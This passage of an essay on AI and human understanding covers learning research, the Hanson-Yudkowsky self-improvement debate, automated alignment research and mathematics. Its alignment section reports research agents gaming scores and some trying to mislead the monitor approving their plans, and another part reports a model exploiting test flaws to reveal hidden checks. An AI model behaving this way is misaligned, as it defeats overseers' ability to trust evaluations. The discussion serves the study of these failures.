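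Another method is to ask the user for an attempt or prediction first. An attempt shows her what she doesn't know, so she is more likely to notice it in the explanation. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur combined 53 studies and found that students who tried problems before being taught learned 0.36 standard deviations more than those taught first. *DIY productive failure* notes that few studies have compared this method with other kinds of active learning. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that people followed an AI's bad advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. The study measured decisions made with the AI present, not what people learned.

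A writer can also use a model to get questions about her draft instead of a rewrite. To answer a question about what evidence would change her conclusion, she has to find the weak point and repair it. In 2023 Valdemar Danry and colleagues had 204 people judge whether short arguments were sound. Participants spotted flawed arguments more accurately when an AI system's feedback was a question about the reasoning than when it was an explanation of the flaw. Here too, the AI was present during the test. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that related feedback, which draws people's attention to their own thinking, reduces how much they offload to an assistant. People who offload less may learn more, but that needs a separate test.

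Language models are good at presenting one idea in several forms, such as a formula, a picture and a story. Comparing the forms should help a learner see what they have in common. In 2009, Martina Rau and colleagues found that sixth-graders learned more about fractions from several kinds of diagram than from one, but only when the program teaching them also prompted them to explain how the diagrams represented fractions. Adding more pictures to a language model's answer would probably achieve little without such prompts. There seems to be no comparable trial with a language model.

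The last method is to withdraw help gradually. A beginner learns more from a worked example than from struggling alone, but as she improves, she should do more of the steps herself. In 2010 Ron Salden and colleagues reported that geometry students did better on a delayed test when a tutoring program removed the worked steps as each student became ready. A language model would have to track what its user can already do. Nobody seems to have tested gradual withdrawal separately from the other methods.

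### One question, two assistants

Suppose a technician tests pumps at a factory, and 2 per cent of them are faulty. Her test flags 90 per cent of the faulty pumps, but also 10 per cent of the good ones. She asks an AI assistant how likely it is that a flagged pump is faulty.

An assistant that gives answers correctly tells her that the chance is about 16 per cent and shows the formula. The exchange takes ten seconds, and she returns to work having learned one number.

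In a ten-minute exchange, an assistant designed to build understanding first asks her to guess, and she says 90 per cent. It then asks her to imagine 1,000 pumps and count. Twenty are faulty, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 good pumps. So only 18 of the 116 flagged pumps are faulty, and she can see that her guess was so high because she had forgotten how many good pumps there are. The assistant draws the 1,000 pumps as a grid, then asks what would happen if 20 per cent were faulty and leaves her to work it out alone. She counts 180 faulty pumps and 80 good ones among those flagged, so the chance that a flagged pump is faulty is now 69 per cent.

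A month later, a bad delivery of parts raises the share of faulty pumps to 20 per cent. If she used the first assistant, she may remember 16 per cent and treat most alarms as false, unless she thinks to ask again. If she used the second, she can redo the count on paper and explain to her manager why an alarm is now more likely to mean a faulty pump.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer tested the central step of the second approach in 2001, with a computer tutorial that involved no AI. They taught some people to turn percentages into counts and others to put the percentages into the formula. Those who learned to use counts solved more problems straight away and lost less of the skill over time.

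### Would anyone choose the slower tool?

An obvious objection, with good evidence behind it, is that people will pay for the ten-second answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter instructions, about a quarter still did. Employers also have a reason to prefer quick answers, because they get the output immediately but lose the benefit of any skill a worker has gained when she changes jobs.

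Carter and Nielsen raise the related problem that a really new representation usually looks strange at first. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions in 1948, he baffled other physicists, who preferred Julian Schwinger's more conventional algebra. They later found the diagrams more powerful. A company that drops every feature new users dislike would therefore reject representations like Feynman's diagrams.

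In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released slower modes in which their chatbots guide students with questions. A student can leave such a mode with a click, so it mostly helps people who already want to learn. Liu and colleagues expect such measures to help only a little, and want companies to develop models with users' long-term abilities in mind.

Tests without AI can also change what people want from a tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. It found a pattern in their practice records that it links to AI use. The pattern was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major competitions. The paper's explanation is that qualifying for these competitions requires acquired skill, so people who use AI to support their practice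 can qualify, while those who use it as a substitute do not. But nobody was assigned to either habit, so strong programmers may simply use AI better. Still, someone who has to pass a test without AI has a reason to choose the slower tool. The objection is strongest where there is no such test, as in most offices.

### When offloading is harmless

Another defence of the fast answer is that people lose nothing by forgetting a skill they no longer need. Hardly anyone can now find a square root by hand, and it rarely matters. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculator use in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to harm those skills.

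That exception fits the reply from Liu and colleagues, who argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though fractions may seem like something to leave to a calculator. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* mentions a similar worry in medicine, where educators use the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI from the start and never develop a skill. An experienced lawyer who has a model draft a routine letter is in a different position, because she could write it herself and knows what a bad one looks like.

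The defence is weakest for people who have to check the AI's work or take over when it fails. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. The doctors were experienced, but in colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the fall.

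Checking an answer doesn't always take the skill needed to produce it. Lean can check a proof, and a driver can tell whether a route got her home. People can safely hand over more of the work when an easy, independent test will catch the mistakes. A programmer who reviews code by reading it has no such test for many kinds of error, and finding errors was the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's assisted group did worst. Programmers who review this way need regular practice without the model, even though it slows them down that day. Bastani and colleagues mention a precedent: the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed.

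## From augmented researchers to AI that improves AI

In Engelbart's loop, people use better tools to build the next ones. Researchers at AI companies now use language models this way, and they hand over more steps as the models improve. If models eventually do most of the work of producing better models, the loop may no longer depend on how quickly people learn.

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote about this as recursive self-improvement. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this process can run through people, AI agents,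 automated tests and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next, so no program has to rewrite its own code. By that standard, Engelbart's laboratory was also attempting recursive self-improvement.

### The 2008 exchange about Engelbart

In November 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether an AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, using Engelbart's laboratory as an example. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

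Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the main improvements to itself and uses them to make its toolmakers more productive, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Tools have always helped improve other tools, he wrote, but bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. No more than three such bursts in human history have substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

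In "Engelbart as UberTool?", Hanson wrote that Engelbart was the person he knew who had come closest to carrying out such a plan. Engelbart saw very early that computer tools could improve one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the team came nowhere near displacing anyone, and its tools did not seem to make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have made much difference. Useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to take over the world by improving themselves if UberTool could not.

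Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the tools never improved their users' brains. He compared the tools to an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Running the compiler on its own code makes it faster, but it still makes the same changes as before, so the gain comes only once. Even if the extra speed did lead to further improvements, they might shrink. In his example, the total speedup rises from 20 per cent to 24 per cent, then to 24.8 per cent, and never gets past 25 per cent.

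Each improvement in that example produces another one-fifth its size. Yudkowsky called this ratio k, the symbol physicists use for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear chain reaction. A reaction with k below 1 dies out, while one with k above 1 grows until something stops it.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's k was far below 1. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing went into fighting the typewriter, a word processor that he expected to help by 20 per cent would help by only 2. Most of the work of finding a good argument happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe or adjust. Engelbart's laboratory also relied on other people's chips, electricity and ideas. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive adds only half a per cent to that progress. Yudkowsky wrote that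 the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, or if the tool had been a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's work.

Hanson asked whether an office worker with a modern computer was really only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, and why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how much of a gain goes into making better tools, and that office work contributes little to that.

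Hanson and Yudkowsky both had very little evidence, since the laboratory had not measured its gains. Yudkowsky's percentages were illustrations, and he admitted that his interpretation relied heavily on inference from a single paper.

They agreed that Engelbart's loop was weak but disagreed about why. If Hanson was right, AI projects should also need many people and a lot of equipment, and so far they do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that the leading AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the supply of AI chips more than tripled each year. But a company that could run thousands of copies of a capable AI researcher might produce the thousands of small insights itself. Engelbart's case cannot settle whether it could, because he could add toolmakers only by hiring them.

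Yudkowsky's explanation fits the mouse well, since the speed of the eye and hand soon limited its gains. A related prediction has held up less well. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he held in December 2008 that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself, and was extremely unlikely to advance at anything like a human pace. AI systems have since become useful in AI research, and progress has neither stalled nor exploded. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that nobody has yet fully applied the process to itself, because people still do much of the work.

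### Comparing the two loops

Gains compound only if they carry over to toolmaking and neither growing difficulty nor a fixed human step slows the cycle too much. The two loops meet these conditions in different ways.

| | Engelbart's laboratory | AI research that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The tools and methods around a person | The system that does part of the thinking |
| Human steps | People read, judge and learn in every cycle, by design | People still choose problems and judge results, but developers are trying to automate both |
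| How gains return | Each person has to learn the new version | Every copy can use the new model once it is ready |
| Other limits | Programmers, grants and purchased computers | Computing power, data and investors' money |

Automating the human steps would leave the other limits in place. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiment to finish. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, so a better algorithm might achieve little until a company has enough chips to use it at that scale.

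The gains may also fail to carry over to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI systems seem likely to improve fastest at work that is quick and easy to check, so they could become excellent at optimizing code while improving much less at messier work.

Even within AI research, AI that helps with only one part of the work may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose a training run depends on two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them vastly more efficient, the run will need about half as much computing power, but any further savings will have to come from the other process. This is an example of Amdahl's law in which the bottleneck is a computation rather than a person.

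Money can ease some of these limits. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips and data for still better models. Engelbart's laboratory had no such loop because it relied on grants. But AI companies still fund their work largely with outside investment, so the loop also depends on what investors expect.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Economists ask whether each doubling of research input at least doubles software quality. Software is twice as good if developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and software that is twice as good provides twice as much research effort on the same chips. Each doubling of quality will then take less time than the last if doubling the effort more than doubles quality, and more time if it less than doubles quality.

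Cunningham and colleagues put this return at about 1, right on the borderline, because they estimate that both software efficiency and research effort have tripled each year. But AI does not yet do all the research. They therefore also consider how much more capable models become as software improves, and how much more research gets done as models become more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Progress would accelerate by itself, without more staff or computing power, if

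r × 6.5 × x > 1.

Here r is the return to research, 6.5 is the number of points models gain each time software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, and x is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point. If r is 1, x has to exceed about 0.15, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If they were right, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

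In Yudkowsky's terms, these figures imply that k is about 0.6. A 1 per cent improvement in software would eventually lead to another 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 per cent. The loop would more than double each initial gain, but the further improvements would shrink towards zero.

This estimate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the programmers in METR's first experiment believed AI had helped them when it had slowed them down. But an average over 16 points would not show any recent rise, and the benefit of each point has probably been growing.

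The threshold is just as uncertain. Estimates of annual growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole process. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so an increase of 9 per cent would be enough. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the threshold is about 18 per cent. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Unless software has improved correspondingly faster, this makes r smaller.

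### What the laboratories report

The most direct measures of automation come from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This share counts work at a level Anthropic labels AL4, in which Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

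The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. A person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

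Neither company's figure measures how much faster research is going. If Claude instantly did work that used to take 26 per cent of everyone's time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September, reported no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. The two findings are compatible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that more AI participation in research does not by itself show a sustained process of improvement.

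There is some evidence that models are getting better at research judgement. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for models from 2025. But making a good decision at one step is easier than running a whole project.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional credits for experiments, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

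The agents did all the engineering without human help. They proposed directions close to those of the original authors, but ruled them out after tests on small hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that human reviewers later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning their studies.

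Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were not limited to one model, though newer models may do better. The agents' main weakness was in what Engelbart called the executive capability, which is deciding which step to take next and when to change course. This fits OpenAI's description of an intern that does well-defined tasks chosen by people.

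### Training the next helper

Some researchers want to use the same kind of loop to make AI safer. In AI-assisted alignment, AI systems help research or check whether AI systems pursue what people intend.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed an early version called iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answers directly. With copies of the new assistant, the person can answer harder questions, and those answers are used to train the next assistant. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method on simple algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person. They did not show that people could split up real research questions this way. The method resembles Engelbart's plan, except that the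 gains build up in the assistants and the person need not improve.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticizes a more recent plan. Researchers begin with an AI agent they believe is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The agent helps them study whether its slightly more capable successor is scheming. If the overall assessment is good enough, they deploy the successor, which helps assess the one after that. People hand over more of the research with each generation.

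*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested the part of such a plan that is easiest to measure. The work came partly from Anthropic and used its models as the researchers. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

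For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It took the geometric mean of these results, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The program also disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

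For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

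Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results, but letting them share their own findings may have. The agents closed 23.3 per cent of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1 per cent when they could not. The difference could be chance, since there was only one run of each kind, but Engelbart would have expected a shared store of knowledge to help.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent scored an unchanged method again, hoping for a luckier result. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. The true number could be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 also did the final review of suspected cheating and may share the agents' blind spots.

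The closest thing to bootstrapping was an experiment in which a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch index, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet was working to improve results on the same kind of audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Nobody then used the resulting model to align a third, so the experiment shows only one round of the process.

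### Which alignment work can anyone test?

Engelbart started with programmers partly because people can judge a program by asking, "Does it actually work?" Alignment researchers can judge some of their work the same way.

| Task | Is there a test of whether it worked? |
|---|---|
| Writing the code for an experiment | Yes, run it |
| Proving a mathematical result | Yes, check each step |
| Reducing a known failure, such as sycophancy | Largely, with benchmarks the agent has not seen |
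| Finding failures nobody has described | Only for the ones that turn up |
| Judging what tests say about a more capable model | No safe test in advance |
| Combining many results into one estimate of risk | No safe test in advance |

Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether an attempt succeeded, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose fairly crisp tasks. Even for these tasks, a benchmark is only a proxy, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently when it has a real opportunity to do harm.

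The case for proceeding step by step is that each successor is only slightly more capable than the agent helping to assess it, so that agent may be able to do the research needed. People who tried to do all the work themselves might fall further behind with each new generation of AI. Agents are also cheap. Chen and colleagues spent about $4 an hour on each agent and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Handing testable work to agents also gives researchers more time for the rest.

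The main objection is that errors can compound as well as gains. One wrong assessment can undermine all those that follow, and even if each is 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors could build up even if no agent is scheming, because agents and people may miss the same mistakes. Training on human approval makes this worse because it discourages only the errors that reviewers notice.

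Adding more evidence may not help as much as it seems to. Suppose each of five tests would miss a scheming model one time in five. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but one time in five if they share a blind spot. Copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots because they have the same training data.

In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. An alignment team, however, may not discover that its assessment was wrong until it has deployed a dangerous system. Agents can still do work that people can test, but success at that work is weak evidence that they are ready for the fuzzy judgements.

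Engelbart's test also favours research that makes AI more capable, because capability is usually easier to measure than alignment. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because studying failures that appear only after days of work would take many long runs. A company could delay each successor until alignment research had caught up, but only if people could still tell whether it had.

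## Whether augmented people can keep up with advanced AI

People have to understand enough of what AI systems do to tell whether alignment research has caught up. The worry is that the systems will outgrow people's understanding, no matter how much tools improve it.

### What a one-off gain buys

Suppose the difficulty of what AI can do doubles every d months, and better tools multiply what people can comprehend by k and then stop helping. The gain covers log₂(k) doublings, so it buys people

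d × log₂(k) months.

By then, AI has advanced by as much as the tools helped. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so AI takes about 13 months to match it if the doubling time d is 4 months. The table shows how many months AI takes at that rate and at two others.

| Gain in comprehension | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Tenfold | 10 | 13 | 23 |
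| Hundredfold | 19 | 27 | 47 |

Even the hundredfold gain implied by Engelbart's comparison with travel would offset little more than two years of AI progress at the middle rate. For people to keep up, their gains would have to compound about as fast as AI improves. If comprehension grew by 5 per cent a year, it would take 14 years to double, and AI's lead would double every 4.1 months instead of every 4.

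### Where the four months come from

The doubling times describe the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers timed experts on a range of tasks and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old set. Later, also using METR's data, the UK AI Security Institute gave a doubling time of 4.2 months in May 2026, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic gave roughly four months in June.

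METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden checks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

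AI agents have shorter time horizons on real work. OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon for real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could hide some progress.

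But researchers also have more agent work to follow. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work by an agent as one agent workday, and each researcher's agents now do 5.7 of these a day, up from 0.5. That is about 11 times as much work to keep track of, even if no single task is harder to understand.

The doubling time may also shrink. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in autumn 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the doubling time halved, every figure in the table would halve too.

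### Long tasks and hard ideas

Even a precise measure of task length would be a poor guide to how hard the work is to understand. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to using human time to measure difficulty at all. Copying out a thousand addresses takes a day but requires almost no understanding, while Cantor's proof that there are more real numbers than whole numbers fits on a page and baffles many readers. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that a computer can score all of them and that few penalize mistakes.

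If the difficulty of understanding rose only with the square root of task length, it would double every eight months, and a tenfold gain in comprehension would let people keep up for 27 months instead of 13. Nobody has measured this relationship or agreed on what it would mean to comprehend ten times as much. The 13-month figure therefore illustrates how quickly a one-off gain can run out, and is not a forecast.

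### Can people check what they could not produce?

People may not need to follow how an AI system reached a result if they can check the result quickly. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But if checking always takes a sixtieth as long as the work, it gives people another one-off gain, which lasts about two years if the amount of work doubles every four months. Checking helps for longer only if the human effort it takes grows more slowly than the work, as it does when a computer can do the checking.

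Computers often can't check whether an AI's work is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level mathematics problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Code is also hard to check, and review has already become a bottleneck for some programmers.

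### Is a simpler picture enough?

Another reply is that people need to understand AI only at the right level of abstraction. A driver has to know what the brake pedal does but can ignore the chemistry of the brake pads. Knowing a model's aims, limits and typical mistakes might likewise be enough.

This works for cars because engineers design the pedal to do the same thing every time. Developers train language models rather than designing their inner workings in tidy layers, so small details can matter unexpectedly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions that adding one apparently meaningless token, a small unit of text, can be enough for a jailbreak. Someone who knew only that the model refuses dangerous requests would not expect this. A simplified picture is reasonably safe in situations where people have tested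 it, but they will want to use advanced AI in many situations where they haven't.

### Can AI explain itself fast enough?

AI could also improve the tools people use to understand it, so that comprehension grows along with AI, but only part of the work of understanding would speed up. Suppose a mathematician needs 100 hours to understand a new proof. She spends 70 of them looking up background and filling in missing steps, and 30 reading, trying examples and getting used to the ideas. A model could take over the first 70 hours of work and get better at it every year. Even if it did that work instantly, she would still need the other 30 hours. She would be 3.3 times as fast, enough to keep up with AI for about seven more months.

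Better AI does not by itself make her read or learn faster, so to shorten the other 30 hours, the model would have to find an explanation with fewer or simpler ideas. It may sometimes succeed, as Commelin did when he simplified part of Scholze's proof.

Explanatory tools can also improve without helping people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes using AI agents to develop interpretable statistical models. The readers in its tests were language models, and it leaves open whether people would find the statistical models easy to interpret.

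### Lessons from AlphaZero and AlphaGo

People can learn at least some things from systems that far outplay them. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the 2025 chess study, describes how the researchers chose what to teach. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to plans in its games. They kept only patterns that contained something missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples.

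The four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, chose moves in one set of positions before studying AlphaZero's analysis and in a new set afterwards. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Positions in each set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

The fourth player improved by a single position. There was no control group, so the second set may have been easier. The concepts had also passed a test of whether another system could learn them, so the experiment provides little evidence about ideas that are harder to teach.

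The players' comments are better evidence of understanding. One explained that a quiet queen move kept out an enemy knight and prepared a pawn advance that the player called "not natural". That player's score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four. Another player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed a move based on the same concept afterwards.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. To judge each move, Shin and colleagues compared its estimated chance of winning with that of the move a strong program chose, which required generating 58 billion hypothetical game patterns.

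Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to break away from traditional strategies. Their data don't rule out other causes, and a player can copy a good move without understanding it.

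Both games have a clear winner, so players find out whether a lesson helped. Professional Go players improved, but the programs stayed far ahead. Still, people can sometimes beat a stronger program by understanding just one weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by using a flaw that another program had helped to find.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

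Mathematics now provides a much harder test. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had versions that the proof assistant Lean could check.

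Even when Lean accepts a proof, someone has to check that the formal statement means what its readers think it means. People can also know that a statement is true without understanding why, as with the four-colour theorem.

A small example shows the difference. The first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, or 4². To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a student can note that this is true for n = 1, and that if it is true for n, adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². She can check every line and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. If she builds a square out of counters, starting from one corner, she will see that each new L-shaped layer needs two more counters than the last. She can then work out that the first n even numbers, each 1 more than the matching odd number, add up to n² + n.

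Mathematicians need far longer to understand research at this level. If one specialist spent two weeks on the main result of each family, the whole collection would take more than 14 years. Specialists can share the work, but only a few people may know a particular area well enough. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports doubts about whether AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to build on. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter about the AI companies' rush to solve problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that they warned the rush threatened the purpose of mathematics.

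There are signs that mathematicians have absorbed some earlier results. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says this work has already inspired further developments. That is the company's own account. If people did the later work, though, it is good evidence that they understood the idea, since they used it in a new problem.

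Close reading also reveals problems that proof checkers aren't designed to detect, such as improper citation. Scientific American reports that experts who worked through a nearly 250-page paper on earlier results from OpenAI found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Some developers are trying to provide both certainty and understanding. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) quotes Ken Ono, founding mathematician of the start-up Axiom, as saying that the company pairs proofs people can read with versions Lean can check. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops on understanding major results produced by AI.

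### Models that teach people about themselves

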